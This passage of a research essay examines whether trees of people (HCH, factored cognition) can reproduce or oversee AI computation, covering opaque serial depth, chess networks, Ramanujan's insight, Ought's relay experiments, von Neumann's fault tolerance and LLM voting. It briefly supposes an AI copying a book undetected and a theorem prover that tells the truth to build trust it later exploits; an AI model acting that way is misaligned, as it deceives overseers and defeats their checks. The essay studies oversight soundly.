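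The measured depth also depends on what people can read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the text and a list of numbers for each position. If nobody can read those numbers, the depth is about 26 times as large as if people can.

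| Model | Depth, at most | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,954 | Sheffield and colleagues, stronger gates |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, by hand |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | Engels and colleagues, by program |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | Engels and colleagues, by program |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the states between rounds | 23,571 | Engels and colleagues, by program |
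| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 | Engels and colleagues, by program |

For Gemma 3, the program gives figures about 28% higher than counting by hand, because it misses some shortcuts. It is therefore safest to compare figures produced by the same method. Using their own gates, Sheffield and colleagues find no open model with a written chain of thought that has a depth above 17,000. They estimate that the depth of models of the current type would double only every three or four years. A model that fed its internal state back into itself 1,000 times without writing anything would immediately be 1,000 times deeper. OpenAI does not publish its architectures, but Sheffield and colleagues report that its chief scientist put the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

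A long path doesn't always mean a lot of thinking. About 12,200 of the steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's path come from a procedure that rescales 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard counting these steps as a flaw in their measure.

For a tree of people, opaque serial depth corresponds to serial length. At nine seconds per operation, 4,490 consecutive steps take about 11 hours if there is a person for every gate. Opaque serial depth does not measure how many people that would require. The number of inputs to a formula of two-input gates with that depth could be 1,352 digits long.

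### What the people know

Poggio (2026) argues in *A Perspective* that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be broken down into a polynomial-size network of small functions, each with only a few inputs. Every trained neural network calculates such a function. So if factored cognition only required that small steps exist, it would be true of everything an AI can do.

To take those steps, the people need the network's weights, and the tree's size does not count the work of producing them. Monroe and Chalmers' network has 243 million weights, which would fill 2.4 million sheets at 100 numbers per sheet. Nobody could work out these weights from a knowledge of chess; they came from training on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself. Ruoss and colleagues' network learned from 15.3 billion evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches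 through future moves. Those evaluations took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to produce. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses a newer version of Stockfish in the same way.

This makes the simulation useless as a source of training answers in iterated amplification, because people can't begin it until somebody has trained the network.

The simulation also removes the main reason to trust a tree, which is that a sensible person has endorsed every step. If somebody reversed the signs of the weights in the last layer, the people would recommend terrible moves. None of them could notice, because they can check only the arithmetic, and every multiplication would still be correct.

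In an ordinary tree, everything one person tells another is readable, so the only unreadable part is what each person thinks during a session. In the simulation, people pass each other slips of numbers that mean nothing to them. Sheffield and colleagues do not count text as readable if its purpose is to encode a network's internal state, and the same reasoning applies to the slips. The longest unreadable path therefore runs through the entire network, even though anyone can look at every message.

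### Three aims for a tree

A tree of people might aim to produce the same outputs as a network, equally good answers by a different method, or answers with reasons that people can check. Some of these aims can take far more work than others.

The estimates so far in this section, from 110,000 sessions to 10³⁰ routes and 32 million hours, all concern producing the same outputs as the original, as do the theorem about formulas and the figures for opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues allow small differences such as rounding, but they do not accept a shallower model that only gets the same benchmark scores. Depth separations also concern reproducing a particular function, at least approximately.

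Monroe and Chalmers' network plays about as well as Ruoss and colleagues' with a thirty-third of the arithmetic, although the two often disagree about a position. Ruoss and colleagues also compared small networks that had the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. The 16-layer network solved 81.3% of the puzzles and the 8-layer network 79.5%. The 32-layer network did no better than the 16-layer one, and networks with 2 or 4 layers did much worse. At the same width, halving the number of layers reduces the number of routes to its square root, so accepting a small loss of quality could make an unshared tree far smaller.

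People can take shortcuts instead of doing every multiplication in a network. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that models can do the equivalent of about three minutes of human reasoning without writing any of it out, and treats this as a lower bound. By comparison, a model with 27 billion weights, like the largest Gemma 3, does about 27 billion multiplications for each token it writes, which would take people 68 million hours. For chess, one grandmaster can match the network's level of play, so a tree with a single node is enough, though the grandmaster's skill is as hard to divide into steps as the network's.

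People who know only the rules of chess would have to use another method, such as searching through possible moves. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which their network gave a 76% chance of a draw. Stockfish still evaluated one side as clearly winning after searching 11 billion positions, and the game ended in a draw. At a minute per position, people would need 183 million hours for that search, nearly six times as long as for calculating the network. Monroe and Chalmers chose this position because Stockfish gets it wrong. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, Stockfish had only a twentieth of a second for each legal move and was still much stronger than their network (2711 against 2299).

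Reasoning in words is another route, but in April 2026 *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* reported no known case of a language model reaching competition level in chess this way. Much stronger models have come out since, so this may have changed.

Nobody has an estimate of how large a tree must be to give reasons that people can check. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to read a network's internal calculations. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the layers of a network from the Leela Chess Zero project with components called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently individual features and neurons responded to one kind of situation. The features averaged 4.15 or 3.73, depending on their type, and the network's original neurons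 averaged 2.05.

Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for some of the features, such as "an enemy pawn that one of our pieces can capture with check". In their examples, when a feature was active, its rule held between 64.5% and 100% of the time. But many features were inactive in most of the cases that their rules covered, which suggests that the rules were too coarse. They could not interpret other features at all.

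In one position, White can checkmate in one move by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues switched off a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 90.6%. They conclude that the network had given too much weight to defense.

Someone who knows the rules can confirm the checkmate in about a minute. White's bishop protects the queen, no black piece can capture the queen, and the king has nowhere to go. People who calculated this network by hand could work for millions of hours and then play the pawn capture. Reading the features would explain why the network outputs that move but not give them a good reason to play it.

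Checkmate is an unusually easy case because people can verify it directly from the rules. In another of Monroe and Chalmers' positions, their network favors a quiet pawn move that traps an enemy rook. Stockfish searched hundreds of millions of positions but didn't detect that it was in trouble until several moves later. Once somebody points out the trap, a decent player can check in a few minutes whether the rook can escape. Checking that the trap is worth more than the alternatives is harder, because people need separate reasons to judge each alternative. The size of the tree depends on how many further reasons people need before they reach claims they can check by looking at the board, and on whether anyone notices the trap at all.

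## Ramanujan's continued fraction: judgments made inside one person

A grandmaster working alone can match a chess network, but nobody knows how to divide the grandmaster's skill among people who lack it. The best-known example of this problem is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920), who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them unlike anything his colleagues had seen.

In 1914, *The Strand Magazine* printed a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1. In the version Quanta Magazine (2016) gives, the reader has to find the house where the numbers to its left add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Prasanta Mahalanobis, a fellow student at Cambridge, solved it in a few minutes by trial and error, according to Bhavana's *Timeless Geniuses, Celestial Clocks and Continued Fractions*. He then read the puzzle to Ramanujan, who was cooking.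 Ramanujan immediately dictated a continued fraction that gave the answer for this street and every other street with such a house. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to his mind.

### From the street to the square root of 2

Waldschmidt (2022), in *On the Ramanujan street puzzle of Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis*, works out the answer in a few lines. Suppose the house is number m on a street of n houses. The numbers to its left add up to m(m − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − m(m + 1)/2. These are equal when 2m² = n(n + 1). If we write x = 2n + 1 and y = 2m, this becomes

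x² − 2y² = 1

This is an example of Pell's equation. It says that x/y is very close to √2, and mathematicians have a standard way to find such fractions:

√2 = 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)))

Cutting the continued fraction off after one term, then two, and so on gives 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every second fraction, starting with 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short. The next solution, 577/408, gives house 204 on a street of 288.

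Mahalanobis had forgotten the details by the time he told the story, so nobody knows exactly what Ramanujan dictated. Butcher, in *On Ramanujan, continued fractions and an interesting street number*, guesses that it was 3 − 1/(6 − 1/(6 − …)). Cutting this off at successive points gives 3/1, 17/6, 99/35 and 577/204, whose denominators are the house numbers 1, 6, 35 and 204.

Anyone can check the answer in a minute or two, because 203 × 204/2 = 20,706 and the houses from 205 to 288 add up to the same total. Finding the answer takes more work, and how much more depends on what people notice. A tree of 451 people could test every street length from 50 to 500. Someone who notices that n and n + 1 never share a factor has far fewer lengths to test, because whichever of the two is odd must then be a square, and only seven odd squares are in the right range.

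| Method | Streets of 50 to 500 houses | Streets of up to 2 million houses |
|---|---|---|
| Test every length | 451 tests | 2,000,000 tests |
| Test odd squares | 7 tests | 707 tests |
| Use the continued fraction | 4 solutions in order | 9 solutions in order |

People can run all the tests at the same time but must work through the continued fraction in order, though it needs so few steps that this hardly matters. The continued fraction saves far more work on other equations of this type. In the 12th century, Bhaskara II gave a solution to x² − 61y² = 1 with x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. Trying each value of y would take about 226 million attempts, while the continued fraction for √61 reaches the solution in about 20 terms. One person could check this solution by long multiplication.

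The story may make Ramanujan's thinking sound more mysterious than it was. One reader argued that an experienced mathematician could see within a minute that the puzzle leads to Pell's equation, and that the step from there to continued fractions is automatic. Ramanujan also famously told a visitor that 1729, the number of the visitor's taxi, was the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways. Bruce Berndt, the mathematician who proved the results in Ramanujan's early notebooks, says Ramanujan had recorded this in a notebook years before. If the reader and Berndt are right, Ramanujan's quick answers came from long practice, but a person who works for 15 minutes has no time for that either.

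### What the tree would have to know

The example matters for AI safety because people want to use a tree to oversee an AI. Suppose an AI writes a novel by copying an obscure book. The overseer can penalize the copying only by finding out where the text came from, which the AI already knows.

Christiano (2019) tried to define the required ability in *Towards formalizing universality*. One system *epistemically dominates* another if, once we know what the first believes, learning what the second believes would not change our minds. For example, suppose a tree gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and an AI gives it 90%. If we think the tree dominates the AI, we settle on 30%, because we expect the tree to have taken into account whatever led the AI to 90%. Whether one system dominates another depends on who is judging, since a person who knows something the tree doesn't would not always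 defer to it.

An AI may not report its beliefs honestly, so Christiano allows people to ascribe beliefs to it by any reasonable method. For example, they could assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out from its moves which positions it considers lost. A way of answering questions is *ascription universal* if it can dominate every computation, whichever reasonable method people use to ascribe beliefs. It may use more resources for more complex computations, since no system of a fixed size could dominate them all.

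In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Zhu pointed out that if HCH is ascription universal, it must dominate an AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepted that explicit reasoning can verify Ramanujan's results, but saw no reason to expect that it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

Christiano replied that a tree may use an intuition simply because it works. People in the tree can check how often the prover's past claims were true and, if the record is good, rely on the next one. The tree has to do more only if the same intuition also contains information that people cannot test in this way. The worst case would be a prover that tells the truth to gain trust it can exploit later. A good record would not reveal this, so people would need to know what was going on inside the prover.

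This reply seems to deal with the street puzzle, where people can check every answer. It reduces Zhu's demand but does not remove it, because people most need an overseer when they can't check answers themselves.

### How much larger the tree must be

Christiano assumed that understanding a computation takes only slightly more work than running it. If a tree with a budget of N can run a computation, a tree with a budget of kN, for some fixed k, should dominate that computation. He described a bound of this kind as a goal in the discussion of *Towards formalizing universality*.

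People can run a computation without understanding it, like those who calculated a chess network by hand and learned nothing about the position. Wei Dai, a commenter on Zhu's post, guessed that the tree would have to reverse-engineer the theorem prover. This might require people to untangle a convoluted algorithm and develop new theory to explain why it works. Dai thought the work required could easily grow faster than linearly in N, or even faster than any polynomial.

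The difference grows when one tree has to oversee another. Suppose an AI's computation takes 1,000 sessions of human work, and there are three rounds of oversight, each covering the one before. If each round needs ten times as many sessions as the last, the final round takes a million. If each round needs the square of the last round's number, the final round takes 10²⁴.

Christiano also wanted to use the assumption to make HCH itself safer. In a huge tree, harmful ideas might spread because they are persuasive, even if everyone means well. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah describes a plan in which a second tree inspects the work of the first. If the first tree goes wrong with probability ε, the second, which is k times as large, goes wrong with probability kε. Three inspections and a majority vote reduce the chance that a failure gets through to about k²ε². With ε at one in a million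 and k = 10, this is one in 10 billion. With k = 1,000, it is one in a million, the same as without inspections. If k grows with the size of the tree, the inspections stop helping once the tree is large enough.

Another commenter on Zhu's post suggested that the inspectors could reject anything they fail to understand within their budget. That would protect the tree, but the inspectors would also reject any reasoning like Ramanujan's that they could not follow.

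Christiano's examples show why a small k is only a hope. In one, a program predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints. Each row stands for some fact about the world, but the rows are unlabeled. To learn what information the program contains, people have to work out what the rows mean. Christiano hoped that this would not be much harder than finding the program. But an argument for why a method works might be much longer than the method, and he expected some good methods to have no clean argument at all.

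Two years later, in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu treated Dai's kind of worry as a serious possibility. They compared an AI that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a given protein folds as it does. They thought the second could plausibly take far more computation to train. Training and scientific explanation are different ways of gaining knowledge, and either could need less computation for a given subject. Because they were looking for methods that work even in the worst case, they only had to show that nobody could rule this out.

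### Experience as a stronger gate

In the essay *Intuition*, Harth argues that intuition is not a special way of thinking. The brain hides nearly all its steps, whether someone is catching a ball or multiplying two small numbers, and people call it intuition only when they can't explain the result afterwards. Harth calls these hidden steps primitives because the person using them can't break them down further. Most people have a primitive for working out where a ball will land. A professional chess player has many for judging positions, and Ramanujan had some for continued fractions.

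In circuit terms, a primitive is a gate. What a tree of a given size can do depends on its gates. In the parity example, one person who counts ten bits replaced about a thousand AND and OR gates. Solving the street puzzle takes the formula for adding consecutive numbers, some algebra and a method for Pell's equation. Someone who knows all three needs no subquestions. For someone who doesn't know the method for Pell's equation, the rest of the tree has to rediscover it or fall back on testing streets.

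If each expert's step could be replaced by at most g ordinary ones, a tree of ordinary people would be at most g times as large as a tree of experts. If g stayed the same for larger problems, this would be the small, fixed overhead that Christiano assumed. Nobody knows a value of g for steps like Ramanujan's, and the people who take such steps can't supply one because they aren't aware of the work behind them.

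People in the tree could also try to acquire new primitives. Harth thinks this usually takes talent and long experience, and mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field, which is probably not literally true. Ten thousand hours is 40,000 sessions of 15 minutes. A tree can contain that many sessions, but if a new person starts each one, everybody gets only the first 15 minutes of practice. Harth concludes that one person thinking for a long time could learn many things that a tree cannot.

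Some knowledge is short enough to pass on. For example, to find the next street length, a person multiplies the last one by six, subtracts the one before it and adds 2, so 6 × 49 − 8 + 2 = 288. Anyone can learn this rule in a minute, so only one person has to discover it for the whole tree to gain a new gate. But learning the rule doesn't teach people how to find others like it.

The limit on reading can also remove gates that people already have. Christiano noted that people can use some of their knowledge and skills only when they see a lot of material. For instance, an editor might sense that a book contradicts itself after reading the whole book, but not after reading a single page.

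### Routines that wait for a cue

Steven Byrnes raised a different objection in a reply to another of Harth's essays. He pictures a mind as millions of small routines that are idle most of the time and activate when something relevant comes up. A programmer can work with the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac, even though the rule has exceptions, because a routine for file paths activates as soon as one comes up. Similarly, a person at a meeting may sit silently until somebody suggests an idea that the person tried last week. Byrnes says that in factored cognition, the person presents a report and leaves the room, so they are absent when the idea comes up.

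A circuit diagram doesn't show this difficulty because its designer has already drawn every wire. In a tree of people, which connection is useful depends on something found partway through the work, and the person who needs the warning doesn't know to ask for it. In the street puzzle, someone who writes down x² − 2y² = 1 may think of continued fractions, but someone who only has to test whether 288 × 289/2 is a square has no reason to.

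A tree could imitate the routines by asking all of them about every step. With a million routines and 100 steps, that is 100 million questions, which would take about 1.7 million hours at a minute each. Nearly all of that time would go to answering that nothing is relevant. Most of the questions could be answered in parallel, so the objection is more about the tree's size than its depth.

Other arrangements would take less work. Before leaving, a person could write a note such as "if a file path comes up, ask about this", and software could search the notes after each step. This requires a shared memory, as in strong HCH, and people would have to foresee the cues well enough to write them down. The loss is greatest when one person sees the cue and another has the relevant knowledge, because people bring their own routines to whatever they read. Byrnes was only cautiously pessimistic and thought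 the approach was worth trying.

### Experts, search and training

The simplest remedy is to use experts as nodes. A tree with Ramanujan at the top can do what Ramanujan could do in one session. A tree can also use different experts for different questions, although HCH in its pure form uses copies of one person. Harth accepts that a tree of experts starts with a good set of primitives, but the tree can't expand that set much. Experts therefore don't help when an AI has learned something that no person knows.

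In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, posed a version of the problem with no experts. Each person in the system lives for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening. Yudkowsky asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without writing out every second derivative, of which a network with a million weights would have 10¹². He chose this example because it has no everyday metaphor that could stand in for knowing calculus. He thought the people could succeed only by carrying out the steps of a program they did not understand, and then their good intentions would not affect what it did.

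Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and he proposed an experiment to settle the disagreement.

Search can replace insight when people can list the possible answers and test them quickly, as they can with streets. Ramanujan's formulas are much harder to find this way. With 20 different symbols, there are about 10³⁹ strings of 30 symbols, and most of them mean nothing. Testing a formula can also be slow. Nearly a century after Ramanujan's death, mathematicians were still finding that brief remarks in his writings contained deep results. They could follow a proof step by step only after finding one.

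Training can reduce the work that a search takes. Yudkowsky discusses AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano offered as a model for amplification. AlphaGo amplifies by searching through possible moves, and distills by training a network to predict what the search will find. This kind of training can give a system new primitives even though no person in it learns anything. Yudkowsky points out that the rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the training an external check. A system trained only on its own judgments will stop improving once those judgments stop changing.

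The street puzzle also has a reliable test, and using it doesn't require knowing about Pell's equation. If people tested every street of up to 2 million houses, they would find nine that work. From these, a model could learn that each street is nearly six times as long as the last, and perhaps discover the exact rule. It could then propose a street of 11,309,768 houses, which one person could confirm in a few minutes by checking that 11,309,768 × 11,309,769/2 equals 7,997,214².

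When people have no such test, they might try to learn the model's concepts instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a speculative method called imitative generalization, in which a computer searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. In circuit terms, it searches for new gates that people can use. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worry that the best new picture might leave out familiar things. In their main example, an AI guards a diamond, and people want to know whether the diamond is still in the room. With the new concepts, people might be able to predict exactly what the security camera will show but not tell whether the diamond is there.

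## Programming in ten-minute relays: people as unreliable gates

People who know everything a task requires still make mistakes, and anyone who builds on a mistake passes it on. Ought tested this between September and November 2018 by having volunteers write programs in relay. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then left the shared notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem.

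The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require writing a short program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The site checks answers automatically. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four.

That averages 72 minutes of work per problem, about what a solo player would need. But the players spread their time unevenly, and 15 problems had five players or fewer. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for nearly seven hours without solving their problem. They had to count the numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighboring digits always differ by one. Their program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit. Nobody found this bug, which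 probably contributed to the failure.

Running the program on only ten-digit numbers would have exposed the bug. The only ten-digit number of this kind is 9876543210, and the program would have wrongly rejected it for lacking a 9. If the rest of the code was right, the program would have returned 0 instead of 1. But someone had to think of that test and still have time to run it after reading the notes.

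One player described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and a few times spending the full ten minutes reading. At 200 words a minute, a person can read about four pages in that time. The same player made the most progress when the notes listed a job that required no understanding of the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players used their turns to tidy the notes for whoever came next.

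Ought's team did not think the result settled whether factored cognition works, because they had not carefully compared relays with people working alone, and players might have found better strategies with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it was unclear whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was responsible for the result. A relay is also an example of what Ought calls iteration, rather than a tree with subquestions. Ought tested trees later, in 2019.

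The four successes are also hard to interpret. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, heard from a participant that one player, usually the same person, would eventually ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Rohin Shah predicted before the experiment that this might happen with 45-minute problems. This account is secondhand, though, and on at least one solved problem the players did build on each other's work.

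### Forty-one steps in a row

Suppose each of 41 steps is right 98% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, all 41 steps are right with probability 0.98⁴¹, or about 44%. At 99% per step the figure is 66%, and at 90% it is about 1%.

This is too pessimistic in one respect, because later players can repair earlier mistakes. If 20 people see a bug and each has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the bug survives about 12% of the time. But those chances are unlikely to be independent when everyone reads the same code and notes.

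The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, analyzed a simpler chain, in which a machine stores one yes-or-no value and may flip it at each step. If the chance of a flip is ε, the probability that the value is right after s steps is

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ˢ/2

If each person flips the stored bit with probability ε = 2%, the bit has a 59% chance of being correct after 41 steps. This is higher than the 44% chance that nobody flips it, because two flips cancel out. After 200 steps the chance is almost exactly 50%, so the stored bit is almost independent of the original. Gács (1986) concluded that stored information decays unless something actively maintains it, and that reliable computation with unreliable parts needs massive parallelism, which a relay lacks because only one person works at a time.

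### Three voters and someone to count

Von Neumann's remedy was to do the same work three times and take the majority answer. If each of three people is independently wrong with probability p, at least two are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 2%, that is about 0.12%. With three voters at each of 41 steps (123 people in all) and no mistakes in counting the votes, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 44% for one person per step.

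In a circuit, however, the part that counts the votes is another unreliable gate. If it fails with probability ε, the chance of a wrong result is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)

When p and ε are both 2%, the result is wrong 2.1% of the time, so voting makes a single step slightly worse. No arrangement can be more reliable than its last gate. Voting reduces the error only if this expression is smaller than p. For p below 1/2, some algebra turns that condition into

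ε < (1 − 2ε) × p(1 − p)

Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, voting cannot help for any p unless ε is below 1/6.

A fallible counter is still useful in a long chain, because regular votes stop errors from building up. Suppose again that a yes-or-no answer passes through many steps, and that workers and counters each make errors 2% of the time. With independent voters at every step, the answer is wrong only about 2.6% of the time, however long the chain is.

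The voters must be kept independent, because if all three start from the same earlier count, a mistake in that count misleads all of them. In von Neumann's first design, each voter therefore relies on a separate copy of everything below, so each added step triples the number of gates. A computation of 41 steps would need about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ people. Far fewer are needed when a computer counts the votes, because it makes practically no counting mistakes and everyone can safely start from the same result.

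### How much error a circuit can tolerate

Von Neumann's complete design needed gates that fail less than 0.73% of the time, because its gates must calculate as well as vote. According to Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, Hajek and Weller later designed a tree of three-input gates that works at failure rates up to the 1/6 limit. For trees of two-input gates, the limit is (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, proved that above this limit such a tree can compute only functions that depend on a limited number of input bits, even if its inputs are perfect.

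With more voters, the person counting the votes can be less reliable. A formula in Sun (2025), *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a maximum error rate for that person of about 23% with five voters and 30% with nine.

Unreliable gates also require a deeper circuit. Sun gives a version of a theorem by Evans and Schulman in which a gate that errs with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information it receives about an input. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions, take in ten answers each, and make mistakes 5% of the time. To compute any function that depends on all 1,000 input bits and be right 99% of the time, they need at least four levels, compared with three for people who make no mistakes. If each person takes in only two answers, errors raise the minimum from 10 levels to 15.

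To avoid tripling the gates at every step, von Neumann also designed circuits that carry each message on a bundle of N lines. If at least 93% of the lines are on, the message is yes, and if at most 7% are on, it is no. After each operation, extra gates mix the lines at random and push the bundle back toward all on or all off. This multiplies the number of gates by about 3N, whatever the depth. With gates that fail 0.5% of the time, 1,000 lines leave a 3% chance of failure per operation, while 10,000 lines leave a few chances in ten billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need 14,000 lines per bundle to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical.

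The necessary overhead is modest in theory. According to Tan and colleagues, Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved that it grows only with the logarithm of the number of gates divided by the acceptable chance of error. For a million gates and a 1% chance of error, the overhead is about 18 times some constant. As with the chained definitions, sharing results takes far less work than copying everything, but it also spreads mistakes, which is why the bundles need random mixing.

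### Where people differ from noisy gates

All these results assume that gates fail independently. Von Neumann considered it more realistic to let failures depend on each other and on the state of the network, but adopted the simpler assumption. Dependent failures make a large difference when the gates are people. Suppose each person is still wrong 2% of the time, but half of those mistakes come from misleading questions that fool everybody. Three voters per step with a perfect counter then get all 41 steps right 65% of the time, instead of the 95% they would get if their mistakes were independent. Adding more voters cannot raise this above 66%.

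Feedback makes the problem worse because, as von Neumann warned, a circuit whose outputs return to its inputs can preserve a mistake indefinitely. The relay's code editor worked this way, since each player started from the code the previous player had left, including any bugs.

A majority vote also needs answers that somebody can compare. Two players can easily check whether they got the same number, but not whether ten pages of notes mean the same thing. Somebody has to judge that, and may be wrong more often than the voters. But questions with many possible answers have an advantage over yes-or-no questions, because people who are wrong may disagree with each other. Tan and colleagues showed that if there are q possible answers and all wrong ones are equally likely, a large enough vote can work for any error rate below (q − 1)/q. With five possible answers, voters could be wrong nearly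 80% of the time and the vote could still work. This advantage disappears if most people make the same mistake.

Finally, a tree of people has no fixed wiring plan, unlike a circuit. If the person at the top asks the wrong subquestions, the voters may answer all of them correctly and still not help. Voting on the plan itself is difficult because two good plans can divide a problem differently, and half of one may not work with half of the other.

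### Mistakes that persuade

In the models so far, a mistake is no more likely than a correct answer to reach the top of the tree. Christiano had worried that persuasive ideas could spread through a huge tree, and Wentworth described how this might happen. Somebody deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, with an argument to support it. If the argument is compelling, the next person passes it up, whether or not the claim is true. Anyone who receives several such messages passes up the most convincing. In an exponentially large tree, the messages that reach the top are therefore the most persuasive of a very large number.

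A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Take a tree with a million people at the bottom and six levels of people above them. If 10,000 people at the bottom make ordinary mistakes and each level lets through one in ten, then on average 0.01 mistakes reach the top. If only ten people produce a persuasive falsehood but each level lets through nine in ten, about five reach the top. The persuasive falsehoods reach the top about 500 times as often, even though they were a thousand times rarer at the bottom. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

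Wentworth also argued from experience that companies are bad at dividing intellectual work, mostly because coordination is difficult, and that a tree of people looks like a very large bureaucracy. Wei Dai replied that this evidence might not apply to HCH. Copies of one person have the same interests, whereas most economic explanations of inefficiency in organizations rely on people wanting different things. A tree could also devote almost unlimited labor to coordination, more than any company could pay for. Dai was skeptical of HCH too, but thought Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and so much labor would still not be enough.

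Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people where hardly anyone competed for credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house early in the pandemic. The residents trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed to pay a fixed price for every unit of infection risk they took. With the price, everyone could see how much their choices affected the others, which goodwill alone had not made clear. Dai agreed but doubted that such coordination problems would matter much in a tree with free labor.

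Shah added that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while a tree built from copies of one AI model has to develop them only once. Wentworth found this more convincing and thought researchers should test elaborate procedures on people first.

Dai seems right that we cannot judge from the failures of companies how well cooperative copies would do. But the argument about persuasion does not depend on companies or on selfishness, and using copies may strengthen it. Copies have no conflicts of interest because they are so similar, but for the same reason an argument that fools one will probably fool the others, so a vote among three copies gives much less protection than a vote among three independent people.

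### A million steps by vote

Researchers can now run such trees with language models instead of people. In an early test, the research group EleutherAI gave OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, arithmetic problems with one to three levels of nesting. One set had a single chain of steps. The other used functions that each called the one below it more than once, so the number of steps grew exponentially. This was the percentage of correct answers:

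| Levels | Chain, step by step | Chain, all at once | Branching, split up | Branching, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 22% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 0.9% | 0% |

Splitting helped every time, but accuracy still fell quickly, often because one mistake carried through to the end. On word problems with five possible answers, worked examples hardly lifted GPT-3 above chance. Solving these problems took steps that required ideas the examples did not spell out.

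Voting has since made much longer chains possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each step, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other.

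If a call is right with probability p and all wrong calls agree, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in 1,000 and a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the chance that every step succeeds is 99.9%. Without voting, it would be about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶. At an error rate of 1%, a lead of three votes gives only a 34% chance, but a lead of four gives 99%. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to s × log s. The votes on one move can run at the same time, but the moves have to follow one another.

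Meyerson and colleagues' system made no errors in the full run, but they found signs that the model's mistakes were not independent. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, the model got no step wrong both times. In the full puzzle, however, the first two answers to a step were both wrong far more often than independence would predict, at least when the system accepted long or badly formatted answers. The system discarded such answers because they often came from confused reasoning, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

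The puzzle avoids most of the difficulties people had in the relay. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. A short list of disks describes everything the next call needs to know, and a program can check whether two answers match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues regard finding the strategy as a separate problem, and report promising early results on multiplication from a version in which models also propose ways to split the task and vote on them.

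### When the voters agree on the wrong answer

Even with the strategy supplied, voting can fail. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces swap ends on a row of 2n + 1 cells. It takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini solved it this often:

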